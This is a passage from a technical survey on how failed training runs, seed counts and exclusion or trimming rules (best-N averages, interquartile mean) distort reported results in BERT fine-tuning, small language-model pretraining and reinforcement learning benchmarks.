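In the later comparison, about 5.4 points of Mixout's 6.3-point lead over the original recipe come from fewer failed runs and 0.9 from better models. For the repaired recipe, which leads by 16.5 points, fewer failed runs account for 14.4 points and better models for 2.1. The comparison is also slightly unfair to Mixout because it uses a version that adds a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. That version had the best RTE average in Lee and colleagues' main comparison, but plain Mixout averaged 5.5 points more than it on CoLA.

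Mixout is a large improvement on CoLA when judged by the average over all runs, a tiny improvement when judged by the converged runs, and slightly worse when judged by the best run. The average over all runs is the right measure for somebody who will train once with the old optimizer. Lee and colleagues claimed that Mixout made fine-tuning more stable and more accurate on average, and their failure counts support the claim about stability. But somebody who read only the averages would probably conclude that Mixout produces much better models.

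How much a failed run lowers the average score depends on the task. On RTE, without weight decay (a common penalty on large weights), at least 15 of 20 runs failed at every dropout setting, against 4 of 20 with one setting of Mixout. The failure rate fell more than on CoLA, but the average rose by only 7.5 points over the usual recipe, from 56.5 to 64.0, because a failed run on RTE still scores around 50. On SST-2, a version of SST with 67,000 training examples, BERT was already stable and Mixout barely changed the average (93.4 versus 93.5).

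### Repeating the comparison with a working optimizer

If Mixout mainly prevented failures, its advantage should shrink once the failures are gone. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning*. They had also found the missing correction, working at the same time as Mosbach and colleagues, and they fine-tuned BERT from 50 seeds with and without it. On RTE, 48% of the uncorrected runs ended below 55% accuracy, which is close to guessing. The degenerate runs disappeared after they fixed the training recipe.

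They then compared Mixout with ordinary fine-tuning, using the corrected optimizer for both, three epochs and 20 seeds:

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Mixout |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 69.5 ± 2.5 | 71.3 ± 1.4 |
| MRPC | 90.8 ± 1.3 | 90.4 ± 1.4 |
| CoLA | 63.0 ± 1.5 | 61.6 ± 1.7 |

The "±" is the standard deviation. On CoLA, Mixout's lead of 18.6 points has become a deficit of 1.4. With 20 runs per method, the combined standard error is about 0.5, so the deficit is probably real, though small. Mixout still helps by 1.8 points on RTE. These scores come from held-out halves of the development sets, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier scores, but the gaps between methods are.

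It also helps to separate the correction from longer training, because the correction requires no extra computing, while training for 20 epochs takes almost seven times as much as training for three. With the correction alone, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 63.0 on CoLA. When Zhang and colleagues also trained for longer, choosing the number of steps for each task, RTE improved by 2.8 points and CoLA fell by 0.6. For CoLA, at least, the missing correction seems to have been most of the problem.

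If researchers had deleted the failed runs from the start, Mixout would have looked about as good as the standard recipe, which is roughly what the corrected comparison shows. But they would also have deleted the evidence of a bug, because the failure rate led both groups to examine the optimizer.

### A 35-billion-parameter model trained three times

Fine-tuning is still unpredictable with much larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes an attempt to make an Alibaba model with about 35 billion weights reason in Greek. The researchers trained it for one epoch on 59,107 Greek examples using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The dataset is nearly as large as SST, so it is not small by the standards of BERT fine-tuning.

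They spent weeks trying to raise the model's accuracy with better data, building five more versions of the training corpus and selecting the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning. Training on those examples gave an average accuracy of 69.5, compared with 69.0 for the same number drawn at random. They then retrained one configuration, changing only the seed, which set the initial values of the added matrices and the order of the examples. These were the three runs mentioned earlier, two of which scored near 76 and one 68.7. This 7.7-point range exceeded the largest effect they had measured from a single run, which was 6.3 points.

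Their estimates of 11 and 40 seeds per configuration come from a standard formula for the number needed to reveal a difference Δ between two methods,

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation across seeds. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. They could afford neither number. The estimates are also very rough, because three runs say so little about σ. Over the 95% interval for σ, the number of seeds needed for the 6.3-point effect runs from 3 to about 400.

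Whether the run at 68.7 failed to converge or was merely low is easier to judge from its parts. The overall score averages three subjects, namely mathematics, commonsense and logic. If they count equally, the published logic scores imply the average of the other two:

| Seed | Overall | Logic | Mathematics and commonsense (calculated) | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
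| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 86.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 85.3 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 87.6 | 3% |

The low run is almost normal in mathematics and commonsense, and its logic score accounts for at least four-fifths of the shortfall. Logic questions have three possible answers, and the score is the average recall over them, so a model that always gives the same answer gets 33. The low run got 35.6, but a model can also score this low while varying its answers. The study describes a case in which changing the seed cut recall for "true" answers from 84.7% to 17.3% and left recall for the other two classes unchanged, because the model answered "unknown" to questions it would otherwise have called true. The low run also left out the requested final line in 41% of its answers, which may have lost it some points for form rather than reasoning.

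The low-scoring run met the study's main aim of reasoning in Greek, as did the other two, and its reasoning was about as long as theirs. It therefore looks like a converged run with a serious weakness in one subject.

The usual exclusion rules would keep the lowest-scoring run. One rule excludes runs that do no better than always guessing the most common class. It has no natural threshold on a benchmark that mixes multiple choice with free numerical answers, and the run's score of 68.7 is far above any plausible one. The run would pass even on logic alone, where it scored 35.6 against a threshold of 33. The quartile test for outliers would also keep it, because under the usual way of calculating quartiles, the test never flags the lowest of three scores, however low it is. A rule suited to fine-tuning might require a run to beat the model it started from, but that model scored 77.2 on the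 same questions before fine-tuning, so the rule would exclude all three runs.

A researcher could still drop the run by hand as an occasional failure, which would raise the mean from 73.8 to 76.3 and cut the standard deviation from 4.4 to 0.14. By the same formula, one run per method would then be enough to establish a one-point difference, and the conclusions that the seed test overturned would seem well supported again.

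Only one accuracy effect in the project held up across many runs. Models trained only on the reasoning examples averaged 73.6 over six runs, while models then also trained on ordinary conversation averaged 66.7 over nine. The six runs include all three seeds, one of which scored low. Dropping that run would widen the gap from 6.9 points to about 7.9, unless the same rule also removed low runs from the other group. A permutation test gives a p-value of 0.0008, the probability of a gap at least this large if the group labels on the 15 runs were unrelated to accuracy. However, the two groups used different mixtures of corpus versions. Comparing only runs on the same version left few comparisons and raised the p-value to 0.125.

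## Pretraining small language models several times

Unlike fine-tuning, which starts from a working model, pretraining starts from random weights, so a run that goes wrong can leave a model that is worse at nearly everything. Pretraining is also expensive, and few researchers repeat it. Those who have done so with small models report failure rates between 4% and 44%. In the best-documented case, counting the failed runs makes the models look worse at predicting text but easier to interpret.

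### Eight runs of one recipe

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, studies how much of a language model's inner workings a person can read directly from its weights. For the reference model, Oskin trained eight networks with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model. Each had about 125 million weights and was trained on about 8.9 billion tokens of web text. The runs differed only in their initial weights and data order.

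The main measure of quality is perplexity. At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next in held-out text, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ ),

which is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 19 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing evenly among 19 tokens, so lower is better.

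The table also gives accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage from its wider context. For the legibility score, Oskin predicted from the weights of each unit (artificial neuron) which eight common tokens would activate it most, then put tokens into real texts to find the eight that actually did. The score is the percentage of tokens on both lists, averaged over units, and chance would give less than 2%. The participation ratio estimates how many of 768 independent directions the model uses to represent tokens in its first five layers. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i, the ratio is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², which equals 1 when all the variation lies in one direction.

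| Seed | Perplexity | Legibility score | LAMBADA accuracy | Participation ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.00 | 34.6 | 0.267 | 103.0 | converged |
| 2 | 19.02 | 35.4 | 0.248 | 102.6 | converged |
| 3 | 19.09 | 33.6 | 0.274 | 106.7 | converged |
| 4 | 19.10 | 35.5 | 0.272 | 105.5 | converged |
| 5 | 19.65 | 38.4 | 0.258 | 98.4 | converged |
| 6 | 21.62 | 48.7 | 0.209 | 45.7 | excluded |
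| 7 | 24.39 | 40.7 | 0.214 | 41.3 | excluded |
| 8 | 39.51 | 49.2 | 0.152 | 30.3 | excluded |
| Mean, converged runs | 19.17 | 35.5 | 0.264 | 103.2 | |
| Mean, all runs | 22.67 | 39.5 | 0.237 | 79.2 | |

Including the three broken models makes the average perplexity 3.5 points worse and the average legibility score 4.0 points better. The change in legibility is more than twice the standard deviation among the converged runs (1.8). All three broken models score higher on legibility than any converged one.

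Oskin's explanation is that a collapsed model has less variety in its representations, so there is less to predict. Two of the three broken models use only 2.2 and 1.1 independent directions in one early layer. Oskin also counted how many of a model's components it takes to account for 90% of a prediction. The typical count is 53 for the reference model and 1 for the worst broken model, which makes the broken model look easy to interpret.

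These failures differ from those in BERT fine-tuning, where a failed run does no better than always giving the same answer. Even the run with a perplexity of 39.5 learned a great deal about English, since a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of 50,257. No natural threshold separates success from failure, and the only standard is what other runs of the same recipe achieve.

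Seed 8 dominates the statistics over all eight runs. The standard deviation of perplexity is 0.27 over the converged runs and 7.1 over all eight, and seed 8 accounts for about 80% of the squared deviations from the mean behind the larger figure. The mean perplexity over all eight runs, 22.67, is worse than the perplexity of six of them. This is partly because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which magnifies differences between high losses. Averaging the eight losses first and then converting to perplexity gives 22.0.

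### Choosing which runs to exclude

Oskin excluded runs on quality alone, fixed the choice before calculating any legibility score, and printed all eight rows.

A rule that removed runs based on their legibility score would partly determine the result it was supposed to protect. Removing runs based on quality still changes the result, because quality and legibility are related in these runs, but the average then has a clear meaning, which is how legible a working model is. This rule lowers the reference model's score by four points.

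Fixing the rule first matters because the possible limits on perplexity give different answers:

| Perplexity limit | Runs kept | Mean perplexity | Mean legibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | 4 | 19.05 | 34.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 19.17 | 35.5 |
| 22 | 6 | 19.58 | 37.7 |
| 25 | 7 | 20.27 | 38.1 |
| none | 8 | 22.67 | 39.5 |

Someone who saw the last column before choosing the limit could pick one that gives any of these scores. Oskin notes that the gap between the two groups is wide enough that the exact limit does not matter. The worst converged run and the best excluded run are 1.97 points apart, about seven times the standard deviation among converged runs, and any limit inside that gap keeps the same five runs. Printing every row lets readers check this and made the tables above possible.

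Excluding non-converged runs matters less for one of the paper's main comparisons. Each unit passes its input through an activation function, a fixed curve that determines how strongly the unit responds. The reference model uses GELU, and Oskin argues that models are easier to read when the curve always rises, as the sigmoid does. Of eight sigmoid runs, five converged and three were excluded, the same split as for GELU. The sigmoid's mean legibility score is 68.3 over the converged runs and 71.2 over all runs, which puts it 32.8 and 31.7 points ahead of GELU, respectively. The lead barely changes because both designs failed equally often and their broken runs scored higher by similar amounts. A researcher who had trained GELU only once and got a typical broken run, with a score of 46.2, would have seen a lead of about 22 points, a third smaller.

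Converged and excluded runs are harder to separate for sigmoid. The best excluded run has a perplexity of 20.55, against 19.40 for the worst converged run, but its LAMBADA accuracy is higher, at 0.249 against 0.243. Models with a third curve, ReLU, settle at a perplexity about 10% worse than the other designs and score 0.208 to 0.219 on LAMBADA, the same range as two of the excluded GELU runs (0.209 and 0.214). Oskin treats this level as normal for ReLU because those runs train stably and level off there. "Converged" therefore means reaching the usual level for a given design, and a single perplexity limit of 20 would probably have removed every ReLU run.

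Oskin rejected a similar exclusion, of units within a model rather than whole runs. Some units have no token that clearly activates them, and their legibility scores are low and noisy. Dropping them before comparing models raised the reference model's score by about six points. A model with more such units gains more when they are dropped, just as a method with more failed runs gains more when those runs are dropped.

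### The earlier study with nine seeds

In August 2026, a month before that paper, Oskin published *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, which reports that five of nine seeds gave a usable model. The two papers very probably describe the same runs, since Oskin is the only author of both and the design, data and number of training steps (272,687) match. In both, the converged runs range from 19.00 to 19.65 in perplexity, with a mean of 19.17, and the failed runs range from 21.6 to 39.5. The LAMBADA ranges differ slightly, perhaps because Oskin scored the models again.

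If the runs are the same, one failed run is missing from the September table. The lowest LAMBADA accuracy among the failed runs was 0.00 in August and 0.152 in September. The two results should not be pooled as 17 runs, and four failures in nine runs is probably the fairer estimate. The exact 95% interval for that failure rate is 14% to 79%.

The August paper judges a run by its final perplexity and by the participation ratio of the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. Oskin uses both because a run can look healthy partway through and be degenerate at the end, and because a model that uses only a handful of directions isn't usable even if its loss looks ordinary. However, the paper then describes an intact pattern of participation ratios as the signature of a usable model, which the screening partly guarantees by using participation ratio to decide which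 runs are usable. This matters little for the nine ordinary runs, since perplexity alone splits them the same way.

Oskin restarted at least two failed runs partway through, and one of them recovered. The converged averages exclude restarted runs because Oskin was also measuring the share of usable runs. That share mattered more than the quality scores. In some runs, Oskin added a loss term that trains the first half of the network to keep its intermediate results out of the directions that determine the output, and the second half to move them into those directions. In others, Oskin also inserted a fixed rotation of the residual stream halfway through the network.

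| Training method | Usable runs | LAMBADA accuracy of usable runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 of 9 | 0.266 (mean) |
| Extra loss term | 2 of 8 | 0.161 and 0.237 |
| Extra term and a rotation mixing all coordinates | 7 of 8 | 0.257 (mean) |
| Extra term and a rotation within pairs of coordinates | 9 of 9 | 0.260 (mean) |

Among converged runs, the last method looks slightly worse than ordinary training. Its only apparent benefit is a lower failure rate, and nine seeds are barely enough to show one. If the two were equally reliable, all four failures would be ordinary runs about 4% of the time, and all four would come from the same method, whichever it was, about 8% of the time.

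The count for the extra loss term alone is also generous. One of its two "usable" runs had a perplexity of 33.0, far worse than ordinary runs that Oskin marked as failures, so at most one of the eight was usable by the ordinary runs' standard. This inconsistency matters a great deal because the failure rate is itself the result.

### Fifty runs with two outliers

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger set of complete runs, with far fewer problems. It extends Pythia, an open set of language models, to ten seeds at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights).

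To look for outliers, they used each finished model's accuracy on four multiple-choice tests where every model size could beat chance. For each test and size, they flagged any seed whose accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean of the ten seeds. This flagged only two of the 50 models, seeds 3 and 4 at the largest size, which were also the only two runs with loss spikes.

The outlier rate is 4% overall and 20% at the largest size. Larger models may be less stable, but this is weak evidence, because if every run were equally likely to be an outlier, both outliers would come from models of the same size 18% of the time.

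Van der Wal and colleagues found the same two runs with a third method, based on statistics of the weights such as their variance. They fitted a model that assigns each saved checkpoint to one of five stages of training. Normal runs passed through the stages in order, while the two outliers left the third stage early and later returned to earlier ones. The outliers departed from the normal path long before their accuracy dropped, which suggests that researchers could catch bad runs early. But reliably predicting a run's final accuracy took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so stopping then would save at most 16% of the steps.

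Normal runs also differ from one another. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between the answers of models trained from different seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. Kappa settled at about 0.5, so two models of the same size with similar accuracy often choose different answers.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the same models to test whether different seeds lead to the same predictions. "Convergence" in their paper means agreement between models, and a run can converge in the usual sense without agreeing with the others. They measured the distance between two models' next-token probabilities, averaged over pairs of seeds. Agreement rose early, while the models were mostly learning how common each word is, then fell as they began to use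 context. After about 2,000 steps the larger models slowly grew more alike again, but the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started.

Fehlauer and colleagues used only seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 to reduce computation. These include one of the two outliers at 410 million weights, and four of the ten possible pairs at that size contain it. The larger models still grew more alike, so removing the outlier would probably strengthen the finding.

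### Why the failure rates differ

The two projects differ in almost every respect that might matter:

| | Oskin | van der Wal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 125 million | 14 to 410 million |
| Sequences per training step | 16 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per training step | about 33,000 | about 2.1 million |
| Training steps | 272,687 | 143,000 |
| Training text | 8.9 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens |
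| What counts as a bad run | worse final quality than the main group | more than two standard deviations from the mean |
| Bad runs | 4 of 9 | 2 of 50 |

Size alone does not explain the gap, because Oskin's models fall between the 70- and 160-million-weight Pythia models in size, and none of the 20 runs at those two sizes was an outlier.

The number of failed runs depends partly on the criterion. Oskin's screen finds three failures among the eight September runs, but the two-standard-deviation rule, applied to their perplexities, flags only seed 8, because that run inflates the standard deviation. Seed 7 is just 0.2 standard deviations worse than the mean, and seed 6 is slightly better than the mean. Nobody has applied Oskin's kind of screen to the Pythia models, although their weights are public and the test would need no new training.

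Batch size, the number of sequences per step, is another plausible cause, because a batch 64 times smaller gives a noisier estimate of how to change the weights. But small batches don't always lead to failure. With the same 16 sequences per step, all nine of Oskin's runs with the paired rotation worked, as did all eight runs with softplus, another activation function that always rises.

Oskin attributes the failures mainly to the lack of stabilising techniques, several of which other researchers have developed for language-model training. The recipe did include some common precautions, such as learning-rate warm-up and a limit on gradient size. Pythia's design also differs in that the two main parts of each layer work in parallel instead of one after the other.

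*To FP8 and Back Again* gives the closest comparison, because it used a model of about the same size, the same collection of web text and the same 16-bit number format, BF16. The paper suggests that BF16 itself may cause instability. About one in ten of its runs diverged, but this rate covers only the first 5% of training. If it were the failure rate for a whole run, four or more failures in nine runs would occur less than 1% of the time. So it seems likely that either many runs fail later or Oskin's screen rejects models whose loss never diverged.

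Neither project varied batch size, training text or stabilising techniques one at a time while holding the failure criterion fixed. The 4% and 44% therefore each depend on a whole training recipe and a particular definition of failure, and neither is a general failure rate for small language models.

### Larger models

Repeated runs are scarce above a few hundred million weights. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten GPT-2 runs by Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) at 124 and 355 million weights. The largest set they cite is by Madaan and colleagues (2024), who trained ten 7-billion-weight models of the Llama 2 design from different seeds, each on 210 billion tokens.

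Most large models have only one pretraining run, and engineers repair it when it goes wrong. According to Oskin's description of the training log for Google's PaLM, the loss spiked about twenty times. Each time, the engineers restarted from an earlier checkpoint and skipped some of the data. By Oskin's rule for small models, a run rescued this way would not count towards the converged average. When a model costs too much to train twice, such repairs are part of the training procedure, and we can't tell from the finished model how often runs would fail without them.

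Extrapolating from small models is risky because the evidence from them is mixed. Larger Pythia models agree with one another more closely, yet the only two outliers occurred at the largest size. Madaan and colleagues' ten models could help show whether outliers become more common with size, but as of 2025 their checkpoints were not public.

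## Reinforcement learning and the choice of which runs to count

Many reinforcement learning experiments are cheap enough to repeat a hundred times, whereas few groups can afford to pretrain a language model even ten times. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment such as a video game, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Its score is usually the return, which is the total reward from one episode of play.

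Scores vary more in reinforcement learning than in most of machine learning. A classifier sees the same training examples in every run, only in a different order, whereas an agent's actions determine which experiences it learns from. An agent that happens to find a reward early can go back for more, while an unlucky one may play thousands of episodes without learning anything. The agent also takes random actions to explore, and the environment may be random too. Some runs get stuck on a poor strategy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated swimmer that can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. The best algorithm tested averaged 214, so a run that never learned to swim can still have a respectable score.

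In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained agents from 100 seeds per task and measured the distance between the 5th and 95th percentile runs as a share of the possible score range. This distance was never above 5% in their image-classification experiments, but it averaged 29% for PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, on 21 simulated control tasks. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of PPO runs failed, and an error bar of one standard deviation around the mean did not reach them. This is because, when nearly all the spread comes from failures, such a bar reaches the failed runs only if at least half of the runs fail.

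### One algorithm that looked like two

Henderson and colleagues trained the TRPO algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They randomly split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over all of training gave p = 0.0016. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) had reported a similar result for TRPO and a second algorithm, DDPG.

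The p-value probably exaggerates how unusual the split was. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so even the most lopsided split has a 0.8% chance, about five times the published p-value. The experiment shows that two averages over five seeds can differ this much by luck, but not how often they do. It was still a serious warning because, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

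### Averaging the best few runs

Some of those papers also chose which runs to average. Of the seven papers Henderson and colleagues list, one reported only its best five runs and another only its best two or three. Some published code included a search for the best random seed.

A best-N average rewards a method for being erratic. Suppose that a steady method averages 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and an erratic one averages 95 with a standard deviation of 20. If the scores follow bell curves, the best three runs average:

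| Runs started | Steady method, best three | Erratic method, best three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| 5 | 102.8 | 106.1 |
| 10 | 105.3 | 116.3 |
| 20 | 107.3 | 124.4 |

The erratic method is five points worse on average but appears eleven points better when researchers keep the best three of ten runs. With this selection, each extra point of standard deviation adds as much to the reported score as 1.07 points of real improvement. In the table, starting more runs also raises the score of either method, although neither has improved. A method that fails half the time will still have at least three converged runs out of ten in about 95% of experiments, so its failures rarely affect the reported score.

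One defence of reporting only the best of several runs is that a real user could also train several times and keep the best result. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, reply that this user is running a different algorithm, "train N times and pick the best". The maximum over N runs is one run of that algorithm, so a fair test would repeat the whole procedure several times.

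Agarwal and colleagues also found reported scores that were maxima taken within a run. The CURL paper, which introduced a method for learning Atari games, reported the highest of ten evaluations made during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER, an older method, in the same way, it scored far above CURL's published result. DER was better than CURL under a common protocol.

Some newer work chooses runs using one set of seeds and measures performance using another. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which uses a language model to search for better control programs, retrains its top candidates on fresh seeds and reports the new mean as its main result. It accepts a candidate only if that mean beats the baseline by at least two standard deviations and every new seed passes a safety check.

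### Reanalysing Atari 100k

The Atari 100k benchmark allows an agent 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, on each of 26 games. Researchers rescale each game's score so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. They then average the runs for each game and usually report the median of the 26 averages. Most papers used three or five runs per game.

Agarwal and colleagues trained five published methods 100 times on every game. With a variant of one method and some extra runs, this came to 18,200 runs and 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU time. They then repeatedly drew small sets from the 100 runs to see what researchers with fewer runs might have reported. The medians varied so much that published figures had badly overstated some methods and understated others.

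The median was also biased. For a method called SPR, the expected median from five runs differed from the 100-run figure by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's real lead of 0.08 over a rival. To test how many runs a comparison needs, the researchers compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they raised by a fixed percentage. Detecting a 25% improvement with the median took 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. They therefore mainly recommend reporting an interval for every score, and they offer several tools for making these intervals narrow and informative.

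The interquartile mean (IQM) replaces the median. With N runs on each of M games, researchers sort all M × N scores together, drop the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. Ten runs on 26 games give 260 scores, and the IQM is the mean of the middle 130.

The stratified bootstrap gives the interval. It draws N runs at random from each game's N real runs, allowing repeats, and then computes the IQM over all games. It does this 50,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Drawing within each game keeps the same games in every sample. The intervals were reliable with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. They reflect how results would vary with new seeds on the same games; resampling the games as well made them much wider.

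A performance profile shows the whole distribution. For every threshold τ, it plots the share of runs that score above τ, averaged over the games:

F(τ) = (1/M) Σₘ (1/N) Σₙ [xₘₙ > τ],

where the bracket is 1 if run n on game m beats τ and 0 otherwise. The curve crosses one half at the median of the pooled scores. One freak run can move it by at most 1/(MN). (Benchmarks of training speed use a related kind of profile.)

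The optimality gap is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target γ, normally 1, which on Atari means human level. A run that beats the target counts as having no shortfall:

optimality gap = average of max(γ − x, 0).

When no score can exceed 1, the gap is exactly 1 minus the all-run mean, so every failed run counts in full.

Reanalysis with these tools did not support several published claims. On a set of simulated robot tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones their papers claimed they beat. On Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated games, one method had only a 40–50% chance of beating a method it was reported to improve on.

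### What the interquartile mean does with failures

The interquartile mean (IQM) excludes the lowest quarter of scores, so it doesn't depend on how low they are. On Atari 100k with ten runs per game, an agent could do no better than random play in every run of its six weakest games and still have the same IQM as if it had played them slightly better.

The effect of failed runs also depends on which games they occur in. Suppose an agent scores 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 on four games, with the same scores in all ten runs. Its IQM and mean are both 1.0. If every run on the weakest game drops to 0, the mean falls to 0.9 and the IQM stays at 1.0. If every run on the strongest game drops to 0 instead, both fall to 0.6. The IQM falls in this case because the 0.4 scores move from the lowest quarter into the middle half.

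On a single task the effect is easier to see. If a converged run scores 1 and a failed run scores 0, the long-run figures are:

| Share of runs that fail | All-run mean | IQM | Mean of the lowest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Up to a failure rate of 25%, the IQM excludes every failed run and equals the converged-run mean, so method B from the earlier example would beat method A even with two failures in eight runs. Beyond 25%, the IQM falls twice as fast as the all-run mean, and at 75% it excludes every successful run.

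Agarwal and colleagues proposed the IQM for scores pooled over many games, but some researchers now apply it to the seeds of one task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports nine seeds per method and drops the best two and the worst two, so two failures in nine would have almost no effect on the average. Its formula drops none when there are only three seeds. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats the trimming at every point of the learning curve, so a run that collapses late in training counts while it does well and can be dropped from the average once it collapses.

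There is still a good case for the IQM. It trims the same share of scores from the top and bottom for every method, so authors can't choose how many bad runs to drop, as they can with a best-N average. It also keeps extreme scores from dominating the average on Atari, where they tend to be high. Two agents in the reanalysis scored above 50 on James Bond, and in a benchmark of 55 games a single score of 50 adds about 0.9 to the mean, nearly as much as reaching human level on every game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses the IQM for this reason.

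The IQM also penalizes failure more than the median does. An agent can score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median, but its IQM drops sharply. The IQM is also much less noisy. For SPR, the expected median with three runs differed from the 100-run value by 0.05, while the expected IQM differed by 0.006.

These arguments are strongest when scores have no upper limit. If the score is a success rate, which cannot exceed 100%, there are few extreme high scores to trim, so trimming mostly removes failures. The IQM is then likely to make methods that sometimes fail look better than they are.

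A possible example comes from Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), who tested ways for an agent to explore an environment in *SUN*, with 20 seeds each. One version adds a score for how new a place is to a score for how easily the agent can reach it. They found this version much less robust across environments than their main version, which multiplies the two scores. It still has the second-highest IQM for the share of the environment explored, at 0.841, ahead of two other versions at 0.835 and 0.825. Yang and colleagues also report the probability that a method's run beats a run of random exploration, which, unlike the IQM, takes every run into account. The additive version has a probability of 0.88, behind the other two at 0.93 and 0.91. The intervals overlap, so the reversal is only suggestive.

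### Keeping failures visible

Agarwal and colleagues intended the IQM to be reported alongside other measures. The performance profile shows failures as a drop at its low end, and the optimality gap counts them in full. They also suggest reporting the mean of the lowest 25% of runs, for readers who care most about the hardest games. This mean is the most sensitive measure in the table above, falling to 0.60 when only one run in ten fails. In their reanalysis of Atari agents with longer training, the optimality gap ranked the algorithms differently from the IQM. The newer algorithms had improved on average but seemed to do worse on games where they were below human level. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports both the IQM and the optimality gap.

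*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the worst run, the mean of the worst 20% and the share of runs that score above 0.9. The worst score depends heavily on the number of seeds, since a larger sample is more likely to include a very bad run. The share above a threshold doesn't have this problem, but researchers have to choose the threshold.

Tanaka and Mahmood object that many papers report a confidence interval around the IQM, which narrows with more runs like a standard error, but don't report how much the runs differ. They propose the 5th-to-95th percentile range, which would include the failed pendulum runs. But this range can also be narrow because nearly every run failed, which is also why the BERT recipe's standard deviation looked good. When they compared four algorithms, they therefore left out the 27 of 48 tasks on which at least one algorithm scored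 below 200 out of 1,000 even in its 95th percentile run. TD-MPC had the narrowest range on the remaining tasks but was below that mark on 17 of the 48, and a reader needs both facts to judge its reliability.

### How many seeds it takes to compare failure rates

The most direct way to keep failures visible is to report the share of seeds that learned the task, but comparing two such shares takes many runs. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, worked out how many for a small task in XLand-MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds. The agent sees only part of a 7 × 7 grid and has 32 steps to pick up a red ball. Reveron-Fonseca trained two kinds of network from the same 30 seeds: an LSTM, which carries a memory from step to step, and a plain network without one. On 64 test maps the LSTM succeeded 84.0% of the time and the plain network 58.9%. (Most of this gap turned out to have little to do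 with remembering. A plain network of the LSTM's size came within 3.3 points once it was told how much time had passed.)

The study also gave each run a yes-or-no verdict. A run had "acquired" the task if its success rate reached at least 75% at two checks in a row. By this rule 26 of the 30 LSTM runs learned the task, and none of the plain ones did. The number of seeds needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference depends on which result researchers compare:

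| True difference | Seeds to compare final success | Seeds to compare the share that learned |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 3 | 24 |
| 10 points | 11 | 93 |
| 5 points | 43 | 369 |

The yes-or-no verdict needs about eight times as many seeds because it discards information. A run that succeeds 74% of the time and one that succeeds 20% of the time both count as failures. If a share q of runs learn the task, the variance of the verdict is q(1 − q), which is 0.116 for 26 out of 30. By the usual formula, detecting a 10-point difference then takes about 7.85 × 0.116 / 0.1² ≈ 91 seeds, close to the published 93. The plain network added no variance because it never learned the task. The number of seeds would roughly double if both methods failed about as often as the LSTM and their failures were unrelated.

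Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved networks three more times with new random choices of action and found that the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs. Reveron-Fonseca roughly estimates that this randomness in the test itself accounts for 76% of the variation in verdicts. With three replays per run, detecting a 10-point difference takes 46 seeds instead of 93. Replaying helps little for final success, since most of that variation comes from real differences between trained networks.

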